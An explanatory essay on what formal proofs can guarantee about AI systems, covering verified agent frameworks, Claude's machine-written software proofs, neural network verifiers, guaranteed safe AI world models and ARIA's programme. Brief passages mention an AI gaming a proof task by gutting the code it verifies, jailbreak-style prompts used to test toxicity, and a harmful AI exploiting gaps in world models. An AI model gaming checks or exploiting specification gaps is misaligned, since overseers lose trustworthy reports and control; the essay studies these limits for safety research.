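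When the language model was given the code, it distinguished documents from tools. It left the list of tool calls empty, so the rule about tool calls was now true only because there were none, just as "every guest has signed the register" is true of an empty hotel. The model also wrote no rule for documents, so the specification didn't limit which documents the agent could read.

All three checks passed anyway because they altered other parts of the proof and never tested whether each safety rule applied to anything. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a check that the agent can reach a state where the relevant list is not empty. This would have caught the error, but not a rule that applies to something and is still too weak.

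Moon and Varshney also argue that a more capable AI can't weaken the guarantee, because the proof covers every action the AI could request. This is right for requests that go through the interface, but effect exclusivity is more vulnerable because a more capable agent is more likely to find a route around the framework. They respond that engineers can repair such gaps with more work on the framework, whereas nobody can currently prove that a model is well behaved.

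It is also unclear how well the method works for larger frameworks. PocketFlow is tiny, and commercial frameworks have many more kinds of action. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model write a formal description of the company's agent framework, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a good way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't prove that the framework is correct.

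### Command lines and truthful messages

The value of the theorem depends on which actions the interface lets the agent request. If an agent can only read a file or call a named tool, a short policy can describe which requests are acceptable. The policy needs no rule for actions the interface doesn't offer. For example, an agent with no way to request a payment can't make one through the framework.

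A general command line is a single action, "run this command", whose argument can start any program on the machine. The same action can list files, delete a database or send data to a stranger. To limit its effects, the policy would need a model of every program the command might start and everything those programs might do. Developers could still prove that the framework runs a command only when the AI requests one, but they would learn almost nothing from that about what the command does. They would have to rely on the sandbox to limit the effects.

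This is a serious limitation for coding agents, which get much of their usefulness from the command line. Developers can replace the command line with narrower actions, such as "run the tests", but running tests means running code that the agent may have written.

These proofs can't cover truthfulness either, for a different reason. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that her parcel left yesterday. Developers could prove that the agent sends messages only to the address on the order, and no more than ten an hour, because the framework has the address and can count the messages. But whether the parcel left yesterday depends on what happened in the warehouse, and the framework handles the message as a string of characters without interpreting it. If a language model had to approve each message, a proof could show that the agent sends only approved messages, but not that those messages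 are true. Moon and Varshney leave deception and manipulation to methods that work on the model itself.

### Cheaper proofs from Anthropic and Theorem

Until recently, few developers could afford this kind of assurance. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

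The project avoided writing new specifications by using existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding random data to software. Each test has a harness, a small program that passes the data to the library. Lim and colleagues describe how the system turned a harness into a theorem:

1. It compiled the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
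2. It combined this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generated the theorem that the program never crashes.
3. Claude wrote a proof, and a checker called Rocq verified it.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library, and the system generated a new theorem for the repaired version.

Claude could have made the task easy by rewriting a library to do almost nothing. To discourage this, the project penalised, recorded and audited changes to the code.

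Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes and would be hard to find with random data. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the total is 180 million (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Rocq checks every line, so nobody needs to read the proofs, but people do need to review the theorems and the models of the processor and Linux.

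Each proof covers a program that runs one sequence of instructions at a time on RISC-V, with a fixed amount of memory and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Other researchers have begun to extend this kind of proof to more common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V.

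A more important limit is that each proof covers only the way the harness uses the library, and other programs may use it differently. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in pieces. Before each read, the library mistakenly compares the requested length with the size of all the data instead of the part that remains. If a program asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof succeeds despite the bug.

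Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted order of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries as challenges for others to solve. These harnesses are harder to verify because the proof has to cover call sequences of any length. Some of Claude's work already covered more than crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, mentions a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows its published standard.

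The project greatly reduces the human labour needed for proofs, but comparing a few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the change. Klein and colleagues specified everything their kernel should do and had to develop many of their tools, whereas most of Claude's theorems rule out crashes in one test program. Claude also didn't prove every target it attempted, and proofs of this length use a lot of computing power.

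*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. It describes how AI agents helped to verify xv6, a small kernel that universities use for teaching. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, slightly fewer than seL4, and its proof has about 1.6 million lines. The proof covers the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the mathematical model of the processor. That model is part of the trusted base, so the checker would have accepted proofs that relied on the mistake.

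## What can be proved about a neural network itself?

Moon and Varshney's proof holds for any AI, so it can't show that a particular AI makes good choices. In neural network verification, researchers try to prove facts about a particular network's choices. A trained network is a fixed calculation on numbers, so they can analyze it mathematically as they would any other program.

A proof about a neural network usually aims to show that, for every input in a region X, the output falls within a set Y of acceptable outputs. For example, X might contain every version of a photograph of a stop sign in which no pixel changes by more than 1%, and Y might contain every output that ranks "stop sign" above the other labels. There are too many such images to test one by one, so a program called a verifier attempts a proof. It proves the claim, finds a counterexample or returns "unknown".

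### Splitting cases and calculating bounds

A neural network alternates weighted sums, which are easy to analyse, with nonlinear functions. The most common of these functions in verification research is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

Exact methods consider two cases for each ReLU unit. If the input is positive, the unit outputs it unchanged, and if the input is negative, the unit outputs 0. Once a verifier has fixed a case for every unit, the whole network becomes a linear calculation, and standard algorithms can determine whether the property being checked holds.

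Bounding methods work through the network layer by layer instead of splitting the problem into cases, and calculate a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. This is much faster, but the range may be wider than it needs to be. If it extends past the limit, either the network breaks the limit or the range is too wide, so the verifier returns "unknown".

Suppose two units receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one unit's output from the other's. The result is y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

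| Method | Reasoning | Result for y |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Each ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, so the difference is between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds | Each ReLU(x) is between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, and the x/2 terms cancel | −1/2 to 1/2 |
| Case-splitting | If x is positive, y = x − x. Otherwise y = 0 − 0 | Always 0 |

Interval bounds allow one unit to output 1 while the other outputs 0, which can't happen because both have the same input. Linear bounds keep some of the relationship between the units. If the specification requires y to stay between −0.1 and 0.1, only case-splitting can prove it.

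The cases multiply quickly, however. Two units can have four combinations of cases, and 300 units can have up to 2^300, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, also proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast on every network. Practical verifiers therefore combine the two approaches. They calculate bounds first, and split a unit into cases only if the bounds don't determine its case and are too loose to settle the question.

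### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before Reluplex, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as ones with a single layer of 10 to 20 units between input and output. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had planned to store the system's advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, but the networks that replaced the table take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

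Reluplex searches for an input that would violate the property being checked. During the search, it temporarily allows a ReLU unit's output to be wrong for its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a unit into two cases, active and inactive, only after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other units, and after splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each remaining unit.

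One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and certain other conditions hold. Katz and colleagues proved two versions of this for 42 networks each, one in about eight hours and the other in about three and a half. Another property, concerning a distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

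Reluplex also found a real fault in one network. Under certain conditions, the network was supposed either to advise "clear of conflict" or to continue a weak left turn, but for at least one input it did neither. The developers planned to retrain it. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the developers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, which meant that the specification was stricter than necessary.

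Larger regions take longer to verify. For one input, Katz and colleagues proved in six seconds that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the network's advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have become much better since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN uses graphics processors to calculate linear bounds, and splits cases where necessary. It had also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

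Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The results varied widely between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about advice to aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
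| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | As above | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | As above | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | As above | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall figure of 94% makes the results look better than they are, because nearly a third of the questions concerned the tiny sentence classifiers. The number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers were among the smaller networks, but many questions about them remained unsettled, partly because the organisers of that test had removed the easy ones. Transformers, the design behind most language models, also contain several kinds of curved step that are harder to bound than ReLU.

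Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. The competition included image classifiers trained with leading methods of this kind. For the largest changes tested on one set of small photographs, these classifiers labelled about 57% of the unaltered images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct under those changes for only about 35% of the images.

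The verifiers made mistakes. NeuralSAT returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner returned one. ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties, but the organisers had removed most questions with known counterexamples from that test, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. A verifier is therefore part of the trusted base unless it produces a proof that a separate program can check, as Claude did for the software libraries. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require such proofs.

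The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions without an incorrect answer. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, so AI may speed up the development of verifiers. Memory also limits which networks a verifier can check. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard bounding programs must hold all of a network's weights, along with tables of numbers for the bounds, on a single graphics processor. To get around this, they adapt methods that developers use to train large models across several processors.

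### What researchers have certified for language models

The sentence classifiers in the competition are small networks, not language models, but they depend on a language model called Sentence-BERT. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier then labels. One classifier detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The test's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. The property to be proved is that every point in the box gets the correct label.

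This proof covers only the small network. A new rewording could fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not reveal a sentence the classifier gets wrong.

Following a change in wording through the language model itself is much harder. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for proving that such changes, including swapping in synonyms, don't make a model's predictions unfair. But *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that when synonyms could replace words, interval bounds certified nothing for ordinarily trained text models with only two layers. The models' true accuracy under these changes could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%. Special training produced some certificates, but only for small models on one task.

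*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Each certificate covers attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, in a single early layer and holds only for very small changes to that layer's input. The certificates can show that a researcher's finding about one input also holds for nearby inputs, but they don't limit what the model writes.

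*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) handles models with up to 70 billion parameters by considering a single prompt instead of a region of inputs. It calculates bounds on the probability that the model's reply passes an automatic check. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible replies form a tree. BEAVER explores the most probable branches first and separately adds up the probabilities of the replies that pass and those that fail.

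Suppose the explored replies that pass have a total probability of 0.60, and those that fail have a total of 0.15. The unexplored replies, which account for the remaining 0.25, could pass or fail, so the true probability of passing is between 0.60 and 0.85. If the developer requires at least 0.90, BEAVER can certify the prompt as risky without examining the remaining replies.

Wadhwa and colleagues used three checks:

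- The reply contains none of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked correspondence of the energy company Enron.
- A completed piece of code matches none of the rules in a detector of insecure code.
- A classifier gives the reply a toxicity score below 0.5.

BEAVER, a verifier, checked language models for toxicity using 300 prompts, each an ordinary test request wrapped in instructions designed to make the model misbehave. For Qwen3-4B, it certified 142 prompts as safe and 54 as risky, and left the rest undecided. For Llama-3.3-70B, it certified one as safe and 279 as risky. Under the same budget, a verifier that drew replies at random identified far fewer risky prompts, because much of its effort went to replies it had already drawn.

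These guarantees about large language models are real but narrow. A certificate for one prompt doesn't cover the same prompt with a word changed. Wadhwa and colleagues can estimate the share of risky prompts in a larger collection by testing a random sample, but the estimate is statistical. The replies were also limited to 16 or 32 tokens, a sentence or two at most, while an agent's reply can run to thousands, and the number of branches grows rapidly with length.

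### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Most of these proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round after each step. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format can't record a change that small to a number that large. If the computer subtracts first, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. The exact arithmetic used in the proofs gives 1 either way, but the computer's result depends on the order of the steps, which can differ between processors and software versions.

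Verifiers usually round their own calculations too. Katz and colleagues accepted rounding in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that monitoring it did not guarantee correct answers.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could exploit floating-point error to violate a verifier's guarantee. They took a network that an exact verifier had declared robust around certain inputs and found nearby inputs that changed its answer. They also built networks that caused a bounding verifier to give wrong results. Their search started from artificial images, so it did not show whether ordinary images were affected. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) then found violations within the certified distance of unaltered images from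 a standard test set.

A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors and still be wrong about the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its calculations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They argue that a guarantee for the deployed network has to cover the rounded calculations in every order that could occur, which takes much more computing power.

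The organisers of the 2026 competition faced the same problem, so they ran each counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If an output missed the required limit by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still received points, but the result didn't count as evidence against a verifier that had proved the property. The organisers acknowledge that any test of such borderline cases depends on the software that runs the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) directly addresses certification for rounded calculations.

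This matters more when a company gets a network from a supplier it doesn't trust, because the supplier could have designed the network to pass verification and then misbehave on the company's computers. A developer who trained the network can require a margin between the calculated bounds and the limit, which makes an accidental rounding error less likely to matter.

### Why robustness is not safety

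Most of the image and text properties above concern robustness, which means that small changes to a known input don't change the output. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, because its answer never changes. A robustness proof is therefore useful only if the network's answer to the original input is correct, and even then it covers only inputs close to that one. Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness around all possible inputs at once, but succeeded only for small networks.

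The ACAS Xu properties are closer to safety because they describe which advice is acceptable in a class of situations. This is possible because the network outputs only five scores. "The network advises a strong right turn" means the score for a strong right turn is lower than the other four, which a verifier can check as four inequalities.

Nobody yet knows how to use inequalities to describe which of a language model's answers are harmful. The harm depends on what the text means and who acts on it. "Take two tablets" may be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another. Two replies can also differ in almost every word and do the same harm.

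Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so BEAVER's guarantees apply only to the automatic check used in place of one. The toxicity check, for example, uses a classifier that detects abusive language. A polite reply that recommends a fatal dose could get a low toxicity score, and BEAVER would correctly count it as passing the check.

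## Could a proof cover what an AI does to the world?

A chatbot's advice to take a fatal dose harms someone only if that person reads, believes and follows it. To rule out this kind of harm, a proof has to cover what happens outside the computer, so it needs a world model, which describes how the environment responds to the system's actions. A mistake in that model can invalidate the guarantee.

### Fully specified environments

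Manheim and Homewood list a fully specified environment as one of their conditions for technical control. The designers' description can omit anything irrelevant to the limits, but it must include the quantities that matter, their possible starting values, the outside events that can affect them, and how those quantities change after each action.

A proof could come close to covering the physical effects of a fuel injection program. At 6,000 revolutions a minute, each cylinder of an ordinary four-stroke engine needs fuel every 20 milliseconds. The program uses a few measurements, such as engine speed, incoming air and temperature, to calculate how long to hold a valve open. The engine's design limits the range of each quantity, and engineers can measure the engine's response across that range on a test bench. Even so, the proof would depend on a description of the engine that covers only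 the faults the engineers thought of, such as a failed sensor or a blocked fuel line.

Roads are far less predictable, so developers of driverless cars declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car may operate. A shuttle's domain might be a set of mapped streets, in dry weather and daylight, at up to 40 km/h. The safety case then doesn't have to cover snow or motorways. But the car needs sensors that can detect when it is leaving the domain, and a safe way to respond.

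A declared domain also doesn't describe everything inside it. Uber's software in Tempe made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although they are common on city streets. A monitor that checked only the weather, the speed and the map would not have detected this omission.

An AI agent with email and a web browser has no comparable boundary. It might send a company's server a series of ordinary requests that trigger an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, a proof would need a model of the server's code and of every other system the agent might contact. People also adapt to machines. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, which could invalidate safety figures from earlier tests. They expect powerful AI to create new situations too, so they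 think designers should assume that conditions will change.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless think that proofs can cover some effects on the world. The 17 researchers include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in AI. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts:

- A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. It should cover every future effect that is relevant to safety and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen.
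- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It can forbid an outcome or limit its probability.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI plans when to open the gates of a dam. The world model describes how rain, snowmelt and the gates affect the water level. The specification limits the probability of a flood this week to one in a million. The verifier checks each plan, and the operators use only plans that pass. They don't need to know how the AI produced a plan, just as Moon and Varshney's proof about an agent framework didn't depend on how the AI chose its actions.

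Dalrymple and colleagues argue that modelling the world may be easier than understanding the AI itself, because an environment can be simpler than a skilled way of acting in it. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Forecasters can use past weather to estimate the probability of heavy rain, but they may have no sound basis for estimating the probability that farmers upstream will release their own stored water. The model can instead include a range of possible releases, and the verifier has to check that the plan is safe for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in this way, as a set of things people might do, without predicting which one they will choose.

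They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so Level 4 on one is not equivalent to Level 4 on another:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
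| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few easily formalised properties | Random tests based on a template |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks define some concepts | An automated search for failures, using only the system's responses |
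| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | A similar search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Tests that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The methods of Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | – | – | As Level 7, with a known limit on what remains untested |
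| 9 | – | – | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | As Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier at Level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. A high grade for one part can't make up for a low grade in another. A Level 10 proof based on a Level 1 simulator would be easy to read, but nobody could inspect the simulator to check its predictions.

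Level 5 for world models suits rules about the AI's outputs, such as "never print this password". It can't work for most rules about consequences, because the proof would have to hold in every conceivable world, and in some of them even the smallest movement of a gate causes a flood.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors to look for signs that the world model is wrong. In their example of a driverless car, a backup system takes over when assumptions about the car's operating domain no longer hold. The backup has to meet a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. In Simplex, by contrast, engineers trust the model they use to calculate when the backup must take over.

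### Ambitious and modest versions

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions are allowed. Even an AI that nobody understands would then have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends.

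Dalrymple and colleagues say a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people could let an untrusted AI search for the proof. Their paper, to which Tegmark and Omohundro contributed, also proposes much smaller projects, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These projects would need only fairly simple world models.

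The idea has since become part of a wider research agenda. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, present research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Under "guaranteed safety by design" they list three lines of work:

- turning some of what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that researchers can verify
- building world models with formal guarantees
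- assembling large systems from smaller verified components, starting with the hardware.

Song and colleagues add that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. Tegmark helped to write the document and Dalrymple contributed to it, so this assessment comes partly from supporters of the approach. Song and colleagues also suggest guarantees for only some parts of a system, which would leave less for people to control.

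### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to put these ideas into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

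The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to develop quantitative guarantees for safety-critical sectors. The programme then changed twice because of progress in AI.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled plans to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme, and moved the £18 million for this work to the programme's software tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to expect ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon.

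ARIA then made cybersecurity the main application and dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that act on the physical world. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as the reason. ARIA had thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that it had been mistaken. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

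Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The funding call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA*.

Much of the programme's output so far is groundwork. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams' task is to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proofs. Several of these projects have closed, while others continue. ARIA is still building and testing the tools that will use this work. One team studying the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people who work in it and built mathematical models of its processes. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI systems for the industry.

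The new focus has a successful precedent. HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, had testers mount sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter. The verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood them. The proofs covered only the helicopter's software, not how it flew. ARIA (2026) acknowledges in its call for proposals that attackers have other ways in besides software, but argues that securing software would let defenders concentrate their limited resources on those.

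Guarantees about physical systems may still be possible despite ARIA's change of course. The existing projects could finish, and Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But the programme has dropped the larger round of demonstrations that would have tested the idea in such fields. Ammann suggests that for subjects such as epidemics and the economy, researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct.

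### What happens if the model is slightly wrong?

Suppose the verifier proves that, in the world model, the probability of a flood at the dam this week is at most one in a million. The real probability depends on how far the model differs from reality. Mathematicians measure this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two descriptions give to the same event. If P is the model, Q is reality and d is the distance between them, then for any event A

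Q(A) ≤ P(A) + d.

If d could be as large as 0.01, the guarantee for the real dam is only

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001.

The bound has risen from one in a million to about one in a hundred. Even if a better proof reduced the risk in the model to one in a billion, the bound would be 0.010000001, still about one in a hundred. Reducing d to 0.0001 would lower the bound to 0.000101, or about one in 10,000.

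The real risk can come very close to this bound. Suppose the model is perfect except that it leaves out a 1% chance of a landslide into the reservoir, which would certainly cause a flood. The real probability of a flood is then just over 1%, even though the proof contains no mistake.

In other cases the bound is too pessimistic. If the model is wrong only about the price of electricity, the calculated flood risk may still be exactly right. But the AI's search can make errors matter more. If the AI compares thousands of plans and picks the one that produces the most electricity while still passing the check, it is more likely to pick a plan whose flood risk the model underestimates.

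Proving a dam safe by observation would take too long, as would proving a car safe by driving it. To be 95% confident that the probability of a flood is below one in a million per week, engineers would need about three million weeks without one, or 58,000 years. They have to rely on physical theory, component tests and records from other dams, each of which requires its own assumptions.

Errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps in the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose each step is an hour and ε is one in 10,000:

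| Period | Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 | 99.8% |
| One week | 168 | 98.3% |
| 30 days | 720 | 93.1% |
| One year | 8,760 | 41.6% |

These are lower limits, so the dam may be much safer than the last row suggests, but the proof can't establish that. Dalrymple and colleagues propose approving an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. That makes each proof easier, but 52 weekly proofs still guarantee only about a 42% chance of staying safe for the year. The figure improves only if engineers use new measurements to correct the model between proofs.

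### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that proofs apply to symbols, while AI systems act on physical things. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Verification could rule out certain mistakes in the program, but not a torn parachute or a faulty transistor.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and warns that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear completely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can forbid an AI from creating other conditions. This is a good answer to Goertzel's point about physics. The greater difficulty, which they acknowledge, is the immense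 amount of calculation needed to derive a useful model from fundamental physics.

It would be very hard to build a world model that could predict whether a newly designed virus would make people ill. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a stripped-down set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are far more complex, and some illnesses take years to appear.

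A perfect model would still need accurate information about the present. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that no one can tell from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from data, while allowing cautiously for what remains unknown. Collecting the data can be harder than building the model. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a detailed map of about one-millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

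Defenders answer that many safety proofs don't require a simulation. For example, a pendulum released from rest will never rise above its starting height unless something pushes it. This follows from the conservation of energy, so nobody has to calculate each swing or know the pendulum's weight. Engineers can design machines that allow similar arguments, which also lets them avoid programs whose behaviour is impossible to decide in general. The reply is convincing for valves, motors and bridges, but less so for people and economies, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

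When behaviour is unpredictable, a conservative model can allow for the worst case, but this often makes the system less useful. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1.5 metres from a car's path and could step towards it at 2 m/s, reaching it in 0.75 seconds. If the specification requires the car to stop before she could get there, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² without any delay, it can pass her at no more than 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. On a busy street, it would have to drive that slowly almost all the time.

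Designers can also try to prove something narrower. For example, engineers might prove that a DNA synthesiser's software refuses every order without a digital signature from a safety board. Nobody can prove that the synthesiser will never make anything harmful, because that would require the biological model described above. The board would therefore have to judge which sequences are dangerous, and the proof would cover only the software's check for its signature.

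### Do dangerous plans need good models too?

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model accurately. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

This argument underestimates the difference between a plan and a proof. An AI pursuing a plan needs only one route that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every route that could lead to harm before the AI acts. An AI might therefore become dangerous long before anyone could build a model good enough to prove it safe.

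They also point out that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. Regulators can find and challenge an assumption about rainfall more easily if it is written down than if it is hidden in a neural network's training data. This advantage supports using world models even when the resulting guarantee is weak.

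The history of bridge engineering is somewhat encouraging. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could probably follow every written design rule and exploit what the rules leave out, and a powerful AI with harmful goals might likewise exploit what a world model leaves out.

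How strong a guarantee needs to be depends on the task. Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require certainty, and a proven 1% limit on late deliveries could be valuable to a company. The same limit on the chance that a synthesiser makes a deadly virus would be far too high, especially if an attacker could keep trying. Model error therefore matters most for the dangers that motivate the approach.

### Does the proof describe the actual machine?

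Even a perfect proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the machine a buyer receives matches that design. The manufacturer may have made a mistake or added a hidden way in, and the buyer can't compare every transistor with the design. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine, so the company could supply a valid proof about one system and run another.

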